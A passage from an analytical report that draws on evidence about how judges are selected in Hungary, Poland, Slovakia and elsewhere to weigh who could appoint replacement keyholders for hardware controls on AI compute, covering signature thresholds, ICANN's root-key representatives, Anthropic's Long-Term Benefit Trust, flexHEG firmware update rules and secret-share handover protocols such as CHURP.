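Szente cannot tell whether the new judges voted from loyalty or conviction, and he thinks his conclusion holds either way. The difference matters for designing a remedy, because a long term without re-election can only reduce voting from loyalty. Hungary had lengthened judges' terms and abolished re-election, and most of the new judges still supported the government.

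### Old and new judges in Poland

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal offers a larger sample. The Sejm elects the Tribunal's judges directly, without the National Council of the Judiciary, and needed only an absolute majority both before and after PiS took power in 2015. The parties that made up that majority changed, as did PiS's need for partners to reach it.

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues collected 10,389 votes by 48 judges between January 2003 and October 2023. The votes come from abstract review, in which politicians or public bodies challenge a law without waiting for a dispute about its application. For each vote, the researchers recorded whether it favoured the government of the day. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If every judge had become more favourable to the government after 2015,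 perhaps because the laws had improved, the comparison would remove that trend.

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues found that judges chosen by PiS became about 16 percentage points more likely to support the government after the election, relative to the other judges. PiS judges appointed after the election accounted for the increase, while those already on the Tribunal showed no significant change. Judges chosen by the previous governing party, Civic Platform, did not switch sides either. The main result held when the researchers used only the eight years on either side of the election.

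They also placed judges on a scale according to their dissents, ignoring who appointed them. On this scale, the judges did not cluster by party before the election but did afterwards, except for two PiS appointees who had taken part in few divided rulings.

PiS chose both the older and the newer PiS judges, but when it first governed, from 2005 to 2007, it depended on two smaller parties, which put forward judges of their own. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues think PiS probably chose more moderate candidates then because it needed its partners' votes. After 2015 it no longer needed votes from other parties. The two groups of right-wing nominees in Hungary differed in a similar way, although there the outside votes came from the opposition rather than from coalition partners. There are other possible explanations for the difference between the PiS judges. PiS had become more hostile to the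 Tribunal in the meantime, and older judges near the end of their terms had less to gain from pleasing a new government.

The study has some weaknesses. Only 15 judges served both before and after the election. The Tribunal's new president also changed the panels in pending cases and kept some older judges away from them, so old and new judges did not always decide comparable cases.

There is hardly any evidence of this kind for Poland's ordinary courts, where the National Council does select the judges. *A judge or a non judge* (2024), by the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (HFHR) in Warsaw, counted 2,447 people appointed at the changed Council's request and called them a "very diverse" group. *Legal mobilisation within the populist Supreme Court in Poland* (Krzyżanowska, 2024) examines how the Supreme Court judges appointed after 2017 have used the law to pursue shared aims from inside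 the court. Those judges are an unusual group at the top of the system, so the study provides little evidence about district judges in small towns.

Winczorek, in *Linking political reform and judicial decisionmaking*, proposes to use statistics and machine learning to directly compare published judgments by judges appointed before and after 2018. He would compare the outcomes, the language of the reasons and the sources cited, and interview some of the judges. He expects to find differences only in some decisions, mostly among judges promoted after 2018, but the plan contains no results yet. The comparison is difficult because most court cases have no government side. In a divorce or a dispute over a debt, a researcher cannot score the ruling as for or against the government, and a new judge's politics might make no difference or might appear only in the reasoning.

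### When the laws change and the judges don't

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also review several studies in which a court seemed to have changed but the judges' behaviour had not. In Portugal, many commentators believed the Constitutional Court had transformed itself during the austerity of the early 2010s. Researchers found no significant change in how the judges voted and concluded that the legislation, rather than the court, was unusual. Spain's Constitutional Court shifted in 2012, but this seemed to have more to do with laws on Catalonia and austerity than with the court's composition. In Austria, governments that included populist parties produced more unconstitutional policies between 1980 and 2021, which by itself would make the courts look more hostile to them.

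None of these studies tested a new selection rule, but they show that a simple count of wins and losses can be misleading. Varol and colleagues studied a new rule in Türkiye, where a 2010 constitutional reform changed how Constitutional Court judges were selected. They found that the court became more deferential to the executive afterwards, mainly because of its new members.

### Comparing many countries

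Voting studies cover one court at a time, so researchers compare countries to find out whether a type of selecting body generally works, which first requires measuring judicial independence.

Researchers can read constitutions and record the formal protections, which is the easiest method but shows little about what happens in practice. They can count events, such as dismissals of judges or court orders that a government ignored. Or they can ask experts to rate each country. An expert who knows that a country has a well-designed judicial council may rate the country higher for that reason, which would make the council seem to have worked.

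Garoupa and Ginsburg (2008) ran into this problem in *Guarding the Guardians*. They rated the powers of judicial councils in 121 countries from 1, for only administrative tasks, to 3, for a role in both appointing and disciplining judges. Countries with the most powerful councils looked more independent on a measure based on the US State Department's human rights reports. Garoupa and Ginsburg worried that the existence of the councils had influenced the State Department's staff, so they used an index of what happens in practice, including whether judges lost their posts, whether their pay fell and whether governments carried out rulings. The advantage disappeared on that index. Countries with the weakest councils averaged 0.56 and those with the strongest averaged 0.50, a difference too small to mean much with only 46 countries.

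They then tested whether councils with strong powers or a larger share of judges were associated with better results, controlling for national income and whether the country had a common law system. Neither feature had a statistically significant association with any of the four measures of independence or judicial quality they tried. Of the countries that seemed to have adopted a council after 1996, 39 had a lower World Bank rule of law rating by 2005 and 27 had a higher one.

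This null result counts against the common advice, which Garoupa and Ginsburg reject, that every country should have a council with a majority of judges. But the data cannot settle who should elect those judges, because Garoupa and Ginsburg recorded how many council members were judges but not how those judges were chosen. Poland's National Council would therefore have had the same score before and after parliament took over electing its judges.

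Causation is also hard to show because countries often create a council in response to trouble in their courts, so councils may be common where courts are weak without having weakened them. Garoupa and Ginsburg say that a proper test would need data on how every country appointed its judges before and after the change, including countries that never adopted a council, which they could not find. The index of practice is also flawed for this purpose because it lowers a country's score when the rules on appointing judges change. A government that replaces the selectors therefore makes its courts look less independent before any new judge has decided a case.

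*Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2022; first version 2014) is more favourable to formal rules. They argue that legal protections have more effect in combination than one at a time. Of the protections they tested, only the rules on selecting and removing judges were associated with more independence in practice, and these worked best together. That makes sense, because a government that can easily dismiss judges has less need to control who selects them.

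More recent work follows single countries over time. *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence* (2024) compares Türkiye after its constitutional reforms with an estimate, based on other countries, of what would have happened without them. It repeats the calculation for countries that had no such reform to see how often a gap of the same size would appear by chance. The largest effects are on court-packing and purges of judges, but the court-packing measure partly records the reform itself, so it is weak evidence about decisions. The gaps in the high courts' independence and in the government's compliance with their rulings were not significant in the first few years but became clearer over time.

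New selectors who had to wait for vacancies would likely cause a slow decline. But Türkiye's government also dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors after the failed coup of 2016, and a national average cannot separate the two effects.

### Slovakia's judges

Slovakia is the best-known warning against relying on judges to select one another. It created a Judicial Council in 2002, while preparing to join the European Union. Judges elected eight of the council's 18 members, parliament, the government and the country's president each named three, and the president of the Supreme Court was automatically its chair. The council proposed candidates for judicial posts, including the presidency of the Supreme Court, and chose members of the panels that disciplined judges.

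Spáč, Šipulová and Urbániková describe the result in *Capturing the Judiciary from Inside* (2018). Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, was justice minister from 2006 to 2009. The council then backed his return to the Supreme Court presidency, which also made him chair of the council. Some judges who criticised him faced disciplinary proceedings. His allies could strengthen their position without changing any law, because the council helped to choose its own chair and the people who would judge his critics.

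David Kosař compared Slovakia with the Czech Republic in *Perils of Judicial Self-Government in Transitional Societies* (2016). The two countries shared a court system until 1993. Slovakia then created a judicial council, while the Czechs kept their justice ministry in charge of the courts. Kosař concluded that the council made Slovakia's judiciary as an institution more independent of the government but made individual judges more dependent on the judiciary's leaders. The shared history makes this a better comparison than most, although the two countries may also have diverged in other ways over 20 years.

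Election by peers does not explain all of this. Politicians named half of the council, and Harabin came to it from the cabinet. Combining the posts of Supreme Court president and council chair may have mattered more than the way judges elected their eight members. Slovakia separated the two posts in 2014, the year Harabin's term ended.

### Politicians, judges and mixed bodies

The evidence is strongest against letting one party select constitutional judges alone. In Hungary and Poland, judges chosen that way supported the government more often than judges the same side had chosen when it needed other parties' votes. The samples are small, and they come from constitutional courts during periods of intense conflict, so the findings might not hold for a regulator that mostly deals with technical questions.

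Needing another side's agreement did not make the judges neutral. In Hungary, the earlier nominees of the left and the right were still far apart. Szente thinks the old veto worked by keeping out extreme and unqualified candidates. It also gave the court judges with different leanings, which is probably a more realistic aim than finding judges with none.

The case for selection by judges rests more on argument than on data. None of these studies shows that judges selected by their peers decide cases more impartially, and the Slovak case shows that a group of judges can use a council to reward allies and punish critics. But no study shows that politicians select better judges. The cross-country null result is weak evidence about election by peers because the data do not record who elected the judges.

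Mixed bodies are the least tested. The Hungarian and Polish results fit the idea that nobody should control selection alone, but no voting study here compares judges chosen by a mixed committee with judges chosen another way, and Israel's new committee rules are too recent to study. Garoupa and Ginsburg also give reasons to think that judges have more influence on such bodies than their number of seats suggests. The other members rely on the courts for information, and judges have more at stake because they return to the courts when their terms end. If a mixed body has equal numbers of judges and outsiders, the outsiders may therefore need their own staff to have equal influence.

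## Who could choose replacement keyholders for AI compute

Almost nobody has written about how to replace an AI keyholder who dies, resigns or reaches the end of a term. Ansari lists how to select signatories as an open problem.

No working keyholder scheme exists, so any comparison of the bodies that could choose keyholders has to draw on evidence from other institutions. The calculations about vacancies are exact once their assumptions are fixed, but the rest is inference. It assumes that governments and companies would treat keyholders much as governments have treated judges and regulators. That seems likely, since control over AI training could be worth more than control over most courts, but it can't be tested without a working scheme.

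### How fast a captured selecting body gains control

Suppose nine keyholders serve nine-year terms, one term ends each year, and a government has just captured the body that picks successors. In the worst case, every new keyholder does what the government wants, though real appointees are less reliable. The government then controls *t* keys after *t* years. If *k* signatures are required to authorise chips, it can authorise them alone after *k* years and block authorisation alone after 10 − *k* years.

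| Signatures required | Years until the government can authorise alone | Years until it can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to ten. Requiring one more signature means the government gains the power to authorise a year later and the power to block a year sooner, so changing the threshold cannot delay both.

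Under a 5-of-9 rule, control passes all at once. The old keyholders can authorise chips without the new ones for four years, and in the fifth year the new ones become able to do so without the old. Under a 7-of-9 rule, neither group can authorise chips without the other for four years, between the third vacancy and the seventh. That might be a good outcome if both groups would rather agree than have the chips switched off.

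A government can also block chips without appointing anyone, although it would need loyal keyholders to authorise them. It may only need to stop the selecting body from meeting, as Israel's justice minister did for about a year and a half. If vacancies then go unfilled, a 7-of-9 scheme fails after three and a 5-of-9 scheme after five.

How much harm a blocking group can do depends on what the signatures authorise. If keyholders approve only new training runs, the group can stop the next run, but existing AI models keep working. The risk is greater if chips need regular licence renewals. Petrie's security circuits disable a chip that does not receive a fresh licence, and another proposal would require new signatures every week. A blocking group could then shut down work that everyone had already approved, and could threaten to do so at each renewal to demand concessions. The 7-of-9 rule would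 give a captured selecting body this power after only three years, although it looks safer because it makes approval harder.

A government whose own companies depended on the same chips would hesitate to use this threat. It would be more useful to a government that had chips outside the scheme, such as older hardware or a secret military cluster, or that expected everyone else to give in first.

One possible remedy is to require fewer signatures for renewal than for a large new training run. If renewal took five of the nine signatures and a new run took seven, the government could still block new runs after three years but could not shut down existing work until the fifth. This would weaken the emergency stop, because five keyholders would have to refuse a renewal instead of three.

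### The people who guard the internet's root key

The nearest working model protects part of the internet's naming system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that a translation is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the naming system, manages the root and runs the ceremonies at which staff create or use this key. Volunteers from outside ICANN, called Trusted Community Representatives, also take part.

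*Trusted Community Representatives*, a page by IANA, the arm of ICANN that looks after the root, lists 21 active and 12 backup representatives. Fourteen of the 21 active representatives are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites in the United States. The other seven hold shares of a recovery key, which would let ICANN restore the root key from a backup. The 21 come from 17 countries.

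An ordinary signing ceremony needs at least three of a site's seven officers, so five would have to stay away to stop it. Recovery needs five of the seven shareholders, so three could prevent it.

Candidates send ICANN statements of interest, which it considers when posts fall vacant. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or the company VeriSign may serve. ICANN announced its latest eight appointments on 18 November 2025, and NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) says the criteria included security awareness and operational experience. IANA now lists Lodrina Cherne as a cryptographic officer and the other seven as backups. The backups are Tim April, Nabil Benamar, Kenny Huang, Ryan Hurst, Matt Pounsett, Nathalie Trenaman and Alison Wood.

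The representatives tend to stay for a long time. Four of the original 21 have served since the system began in 2010. Six others had left by the end of 2021, and another 11 left between 2022 and 2025. Some later appointees also left, so ICANN filled 14 of the 21 active posts in those four years, including all seven at the eastern site. It is therefore optimistic to assume that keyholders without fixed terms will leave at a steady rate each year. People who start together may leave at about the same time, and whoever controls the selecting body in those years fills most of the seats.

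ICANN chooses the representatives who are supposed to reassure the public that it handles the root key properly. The ban on affiliates excludes its employees, but an operator that wanted undemanding observers could still look for them among outsiders. There is no sign that ICANN does this, and it benefits from having observers whom other engineers respect, because the root key is useful only if computer operators around the world trust it.

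The arrangement also works because the representatives have little to decide. They give access to the equipment and check that staff follow the procedure, but they do not rule on who may have a website. If enough of them refused to attend, the signatures would eventually expire, which would cause serious trouble, but it is hard to see what the representatives would gain.

AI keyholders could veto training runs that governments and companies want very much. They would have to judge whether a run was too dangerous, possibly after billions of dollars had been committed to it. A developer that chose its own keyholders would benefit from lenient ones, while its rivals would benefit if they were strict. Letting the operator choose might be good enough for people who only witness the creation of the keys, but it would be a poor way to choose people who can refuse a run.

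However, ICANN's practice of choosing backups in advance is worth copying. If a replacement is ready before a vacancy occurs, the selecting body cannot keep the seat empty or choose someone to suit a current dispute. Whoever selects the backups still selects the future keyholders, but has to do so earlier and with less information.

ICANN can also replace a representative without changing the root key, so nobody outside has to do anything. Replacing the key itself is much more visible. Before the replacement planned for October 2026, ICANN asked operators of naming software to confirm that their systems would trust the new key. If AI chips used a single key split into shares, a new person could likewise take over a share without the chips' owners noticing.

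### One government or a parliament

A single government is the simplest selector. It can give keyholders security clearance and make developers disclose commercial secrets to them. It is also the fastest option, since it can fill a vacancy within days, and seats stay empty only if the government wants them to. Voters also know whom to blame for a bad choice.

Letting one cabinet pick all the keyholders offers almost no protection against the government itself. Nine keyholders chosen this way can stop a thief or catch a mistake, but they are unlikely to refuse a training run that the cabinet wants. Most of the constitutional judges whom Hungary's government chose alone after 2010 supported that government. Military projects would be a particular problem. In *d/acc* (2025), the programmer Vitalik Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government's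 safety rules to exempt its own military by default.

A parliament could choose keyholders under a rule that requires the opposition's consent. This should work best where parties regularly alternate in power, because each side then has a reason to prefer a keyholder that neither side could control. The rule can fail when one party is strong enough to reach the voting threshold alone, as in Hungary, or when parties would rather wait than agree, as in Spain.

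Spain's deadlock lasted over five years. If keyholders had to leave when their terms ended, a deadlock that long would stop a 7-of-9 scheme after three years and a 5-of-9 scheme after five, both before the parties reached agreement. Letting keyholders stay until someone replaces them, as Spain's council members did, favours the incumbents' side but keeps the chips running. If the chips switch off by default, favouring the incumbents' side is probably less harmful than letting the chips stop.

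Even a parliament that found good keyholders would represent only its own voters, so owners of chips in other countries might reasonably object to giving it the final say.

### Keyholders who choose their own successors

Keyholders could elect their own replacements. Current keyholders would know the work, and winning an election would not give a new government any keys. But a faction that gained control could keep electing its own members indefinitely. Insiders can abuse such power, as leading judges did in Slovakia.

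Deadlock over a replacement is likely when the number of seats is odd, because a departure leaves an even number of voters. With nine seats, the remaining eight keyholders can split four to four. A faction of five would face this tie as soon as one of its members left. Letting departing keyholders vote on their successors would avoid most ties, but not those that follow a death. It would also let a faction of five fill every vacancy and hold all nine keys once the other four keyholders had left.

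The best-known AI body that chooses its own members is the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The Trust holds no compute keys, but it owns a special share in Anthropic that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number has increased since 2023 (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This is meant to make directors weigh the public interest alongside profit.

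Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time and service, according to Quartz (2026). This makes them more independent than most people with power over an AI developer.

Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee in January. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, followed in July. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company can influence who oversees it but apparently has no vote.

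One-year terms make such a body easy to take over from inside. If a simple majority of trustees can elect successors, three of the five could replace the other two within a year by declining to re-elect them. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check the voting rule or what happens after a tie.

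Anthropic's board also shows, on a small scale, how one vacancy can matter. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic said this gave the Trust's appointees a majority of the board. They held four of the seven seats, but by early October one of the four was empty. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break ties under the rules at the time, according to loops. The Trust's side could no longer win a vote alone, although it could change that by filling the seat. Directors also do not necessarily vote according to who elected them.

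Later that month Anthropic published its plans to become a listed company. The Trust would keep its power to elect and remove most directors, while the seven founders would jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees could not dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to act through the directors.

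The plan also uses staggered terms. Once most founders have left and their special share has expired, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers. As with judges, a newcomer who wants control has to wait for seats to open.

The Trust's weak point is that others can override it. Its founding rules let a supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, under the later filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. People inside the company may therefore have final authority over the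 body meant to hold it to its mission.

One reason to have some override is that nobody could otherwise correct a self-electing body that had gone wrong. Anthropic calls the Trust an experiment and says that designers rarely get such things right the first time. But the people who can override AI keyholders should not be the ones who want training runs approved.

### A different selector for each seat

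Each of the nine seats could instead have its own selector, such as a supreme court, a national academy of sciences, an association of auditors or a consumer organisation. A government that captured one selector would gain one key. Under a 7-of-9 rule, it would need to capture three selectors to block and seven to authorise, and it would still have to wait for their seats to fall vacant.

The strongest argument for separate selectors is that they would limit the effect of a deadlock. If the auditors could not agree on a candidate, only their seat would be empty, whereas a disagreement inside a single selecting body can hold up every vacancy.

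If every accredited AI auditor got a key, whoever accredited the auditors could create keyholders. Guatemala's nominating commissions had the same weakness, because each new law faculty brought another seat. Giving all auditors one key between them would stop the accreditor from adding keyholders, but it would encourage a fight over who held that key. A government could also pass a law abolishing an inconvenient selector's seat, as Israel's did with the Bar Association's.

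The selectors also have to be separate in practice. If the same government appoints the head of the academy, funds the consumer organisation and licenses the auditors, three of the nine selectors may respond to the same pressure. Dependence on a large AI developer for grants or contracts could have a similar effect. Any count of how many captured selectors a scheme can withstand should treat those that depend on the same government or company as one.

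### Several states or international bodies

In January 2025, Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed putting a chip in industrial AI hardware that would let it keep running only if three major international bodies all provided signatures every week. At least one of the three would have no military affiliation. Consumer devices would be exempt.

The signatures would authorise every device or none, so the three bodies could not stop one country's chips and leave another's running, and it would be hard to exempt a favoured military. Buterin suggests that each chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. That would make secret approvals harder.

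He wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI systems start doing things that risk catastrophe. He would turn to this only if legal liability for harm caused by AI proved too weak. He does not name the three bodies or say how they would replace the people who sign for them.

International selection works best when rival states distrust one another, because winning a single election would not give anyone control of all the keys. Equal treatment also gives each state a reason to join. Buterin contrasts his plan with the idea, which he considers risky, that the United States should win an AI race and then force limits on China.

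Ukraine's government could not easily influence the foreign experts, but their seats depended on the country's need for foreign support. A great power with its own chip factories would be under much less pressure to accept foreign keyholders it disliked.

A three-of-three rule is also vulnerable to deadlock, because the scheme would need 156 signatures a year, all on time. A dispute over who leads one of the bodies could stop industrial AI chips across the world within a week, and so could a government that had captured just one body. Buterin might accept some of this, since he wants a scheme that can stop the chips and expects that the ability to pause them would do developers little harm before a crisis. He is right about the harm only if no signatory refuses to sign for some other reason, such as a trade dispute. Whoever owned the 1 to 10 per cent of compute still running would gain an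 advantage from the stoppage.

Requiring only five of nine states to agree would remove any single state's veto, but chips could then run on the territory of up to four states that had objected. Some states might prefer not to join on those terms. Member states usually choose who runs an international body, so three organisations with largely the same members and voting rules might be less independent of one another than three separate states.

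### Keyholders chosen by lot

The odds for a panel of nine drawn by lot also apply to nine keyholders. A faction with 30 per cent of a large pool would rarely control a 5-of-9 scheme, but it could block a 7-of-9 scheme more often than not. For chips that need weekly renewal, drawing keyholders by lot therefore works better with the 5-of-9 threshold.

Drawing one new keyholder a year would be steadier than drawing all nine together, but an unlucky group would also last longer because its members would leave one at a time.

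The pool of candidates is likely to be small, because keyholders have to understand large training runs, have no stake in the developers and keep secrets. Suppose 20 people qualify and six of them are loyal to one faction. If the faction gets ten more supporters onto the list, its share rises from 30 per cent to 53 per cent. In a pool of 2,000 with the same initial share, ten more supporters would hardly change it. Training more people to judge AI systems would enlarge the pool, which would protect the draw better than any change to the draw itself.

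Drawing lots can produce a name quickly, but the person drawn may be unable to serve, as happened in Albania during the vetting of its judges. Requiring security clearance could cause the same problem for AI keyholders, and the government that grants clearance could veto anyone drawn. Drawing several reserves at the same time would help with ordinary refusals, but not if the government refused clearance to everyone it distrusted.

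### Choosing successors at the start

For keyholders who can refuse training runs, the best starting point seems to be having a different selector fill each seat, so that a captured or deadlocked selector affects only one seat. Selectors could draw their nominees by lot if the pool is large enough. Governments will probably insist on some of the seats, which is tolerable as long as no single government has enough keys to block a renewal.

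A short-lived scheme could avoid most vacancies. Buterin regards hardware controls as a stopgap, because work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later. If the controls are useful for only about five years, each selector could name one keyholder and two reserves for the whole period. A government that captured a selector in the second year could not choose a keyholder until the original one and both reserves had gone.

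The selectors would then be unable to replace a keyholder who turned out badly unless someone had the power to remove that person. The plan also depends on the scheme ending on time. Ukraine extended its panel of foreign experts by 18 months, and an AI scheme that was still needed in its fifth year would probably be extended too. All nine terms would then end together, and anyone who had captured the selectors by then could replace every keyholder at once.

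## Protecting the choice of keyholders

A newly chosen keyholder has no power over an AI chip until her public key is on the list in the chip's firmware. The chip counts only signatures that match a public key on that list, even if a parliament or a court has lawfully appointed somebody else. Anyone who can sign a new list can therefore replace the keyholders, whatever the law says about appointments.

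The power to change the list of keyholders needs at least as much protection as anything else the keyholders do. Suppose a large training run requires signatures from seven of the nine keyholders, but a new list requires only five. Five keyholders who want a run that the other four oppose can sign a list that replaces those four with allies, and then collect the seven signatures. A rule requiring a two-thirds vote has the same weakness if an ordinary law can lower the threshold.

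On consumer devices, the manufacturer usually decides alone, because the device accepts any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a three-part report, propose a different rule for AI chips. The report develops flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, the sealed second processors mentioned earlier. Such a processor would accept new firmware only if *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed it. (Physical tampering could defeat any such check, and preventing it is a separate engineering problem.)

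### One replacement, step by step

Suppose a scheme has nine keyholders, and renewing the chips' licences takes five signatures while approving a new list of keyholders takes seven. One keyholder's term ends.

By law her seat is now vacant, but her key is still on the list in the chips, and she can go on signing until a new list leaves it out. The number of usable keys falls only if she dies, loses the key or destroys it. So she can create a real vacancy on her own, but a government that dismisses her can't unless it also gets hold of her key. The earlier calculations about vacancies were for keyholders who stop signing when they leave. Engineers could enforce this by giving each key on the list an expiry date, but then every delay in choosing a successor would bring the scheme closer to having too few usable keys to operate.

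Next, the selecting body chooses a successor, who generates a private key and hands over the matching public key. Whoever controls the selecting body can impose their choice of successor. A dishonest official who compiles the list of public keys can also impose a choice, by swapping the successor's key for another. The successor can expose the swap by signing a test message in public, since anyone can check the signature against the new list.

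Then seven keyholders sign the firmware that contains the new list. None of them can impose a list alone, and any three can block one by refusing to sign. If the manufacturer alone signed the firmware, as is usual for consumer devices, it could impose a list at this step without any keyholder's consent.

Finally, each chip checks the new firmware, using a short program that Petrie and Aarne provide. The program computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the firmware, and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who is not on the current list or has already been counted, and checks the rest against the stored public keys. Once it has found *k* valid signatures, it accepts the firmware. The new list therefore takes effect only if *k* keyholders on the old list have signed. The departing keyholder can be one of them if her key still works, but her successor cannot.

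The chip's owner also has some power, because an owner who prefers the old keyholders can keep the old list in place by not installing the new firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify the oldest firmware version it covers, so that a chip running an older version would stop working. They also describe rollback protection, which prevents an owner from returning to an earlier version after installing a later one.

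But this leaves a gap if the keyholders sign the licences. A chip with the old list still accepts licences from the old keyholders, who can set the minimum version as low as they like. One removed keyholder could not do much, but five of them, with a cooperative owner, could keep that owner's chips running after everyone else had moved to the new list. Their power ends only when the old firmware itself expires.

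### The flexHEG update rules

In *Part III* of the same report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out such an expiry rule for an agreement between states. Each device would be assembled with the public keys of a small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. Every approver would have to sign any change to the firmware, including its rules. Each version would expire after a fixed period, for example three months, and the device would lock down unless its owner had installed a newer one. Extending the current version would require only some of the approvers, such as a majority.

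The extension is meant to limit the veto. Without it, one approver could refuse to sign anything and demand concessions as the expiry date approached. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips would have even more reason to refuse, because everyone else's chips would shut down. If a majority can extend the current version, an approver that refuses can only keep the existing rules in force.

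Aarne and Petrie do not give a procedure for replacing an approver. According to Part II, an update can change who approves later updates. Changing the list of approvers would therefore presumably need every approver's signature, as any other change does, including that of the approver being removed. If one approver lost its key, it could not sign, and no one could change the list or any other rule again, while the majority renewed the last version every three months. States do not retire or die as individual keyholders do, but they can break up or lose a key in a war. Requiring unanimity is a poor way to maintain the list of approvers, though it is a reasonable way to protect the rules for AI training.

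The power to extend the current list also favours incumbents, much as Spain's rule on its expired judicial council did. A majority that likes the list can keep renewing it indefinitely instead of signing a new one.

A less obvious danger is that some approvers could agree to a new version and then secretly extend the old one for use in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie raise this as a problem for rules about AI training, but it applies equally to lists of keyholders, since some chips would keep accepting signatures from people who were supposed to have left. Proving that somebody did not sign is much harder than proving that they did, and Aarne and Petrie think it would probably take evidence from every device that holds the private key.

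Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, each with a drawback:

- Requiring more approvers for an extension makes a secret one less likely, but it also makes it easier for a small group to hold the system hostage. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could make demands of the third.
- Chips could report which version they are running, but an owner could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit.
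- Each approver's private key could sit inside a device that refuses to sign two conflicting versions. The details of this still need research.

They also consider replacing unanimity with a vote, in which some states might have more votes than others. The system could then survive the loss of a key. But they expect major states to insist on a veto, because a hostile majority could write rules that slowed down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. States in the minority have even more to fear if the vote also covers the list, since the majority could remove them from it and they would lose their vote on later decisions.

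A state might accept losing a vote more easily if its chips fell back on a set of basic permissions instead of shutting down. This "baseline ruleset" would always allow small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights but think early versions of the technology could not support it. The ruleset would also have to be impossible to revoke, so nobody could repair any security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

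The firmware might also limit what future lists may contain. Aarne and Petrie are doubtful about restricting future rules, because concepts such as an unfair disadvantage to a particular state are hard to define in code. A numerical limit would be much easier to write. For example, a chip could accept a new list only if it changed no more than one key and at least six months had passed since the last change. Replacing five of the nine keyholders would then take at least two years, even with every necessary signature.

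The limit would restore some of the delay that staggered terms give a court. It would have to be in a part of the firmware that no update could change, so its drafters would have to get it right the first time. It would also slow an honest recovery after several keys were lost.

### Passing one key to a new group

Everything so far assumes that each keyholder has a separate key. If the keyholders instead hold shares of a single key, the chip has no list to update, and replacing a keyholder means giving someone new a share.

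For some chips, the only way to change the keyholders may be to change who controls the existing private keys. Ansari notes that Petrie's off-switch design stores its public keys in read-only memory, whose contents are fixed at the factory. Nobody could send such a chip a new list of keys.

*Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (Hacking Distributed, 2019) uses a 3-of-5 example to show why it is unsafe for a departing member to simply give her share to her successor. Suppose a thief can break into two members' computers at a time. He copies the shares of the first and second members. The second and third members then leave and pass their shares on, and the thief breaks into both successors' computers. This adds the third member's share to the two he already had. He now has enough shares to use the key, although he never controlled more than two members at once.

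A safe handover has to change the shares without changing the key, and the usual way of splitting a key allows this. The key is the value at zero, *P*(0), of a polynomial *P* of degree *k* − 1, and each share is another point on the same curve. Any *k* points determine the curve and so the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. To refresh the shares, the group generates a random polynomial *Q* with *Q*(0) = 0 and adds it to *P*. This changes every share but leaves the key the same, because *P*(0) + *Q*(0) = *P*(0). Old shares can't then be combined with new ones to recover the key.

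Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CHURP*, extended this method to groups whose members change. They designed the protocol for blockchains, where computers often join and leave. Its handover has three stages:

1. The old members send pieces of their shares to the new members, who put them together into temporary shares. It takes 2*k* − 1 temporary shares to recover the key, instead of *k*. In the 3-of-5 example that is five, so a thief who has compromised two old and two new members still has too few.
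2. The new members refresh the temporary shares with a random polynomial, which cuts their connection to the old ones.
3. The new members exchange pieces again and end up with ordinary shares, any *k* of which are enough to sign.

The assumptions about the incumbents matter more than the calculations, which are fast enough to be practical. In tests by Maram and colleagues, a group of 1,001 computers completed a handover in about three minutes.

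CHURP assumes that fewer than *k* members of each group are dishonest and that dishonest members make up less than half of the group. This fits a 5-of-9 scheme, which can tolerate four dishonest members. A 7-of-9 scheme is meant to keep the key safe from six, which CHURP does not cover. Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux (2019), in *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities*, designed a scheme for groups in which most members may be dishonest. But no protocol can complete a 7-of-9 handover if three incumbents refuse to take part, because the other six shares do not determine the key.

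CHURP also needs at least 2*k* − 1 of the current keyholders to be present to guarantee that a handover finishes even if *k* − 1 of them misbehave. In a 5-of-9 scheme that means all nine, so after a single death the handover is no longer guaranteed. It might still succeed, since five honest members are enough if they all do their part.

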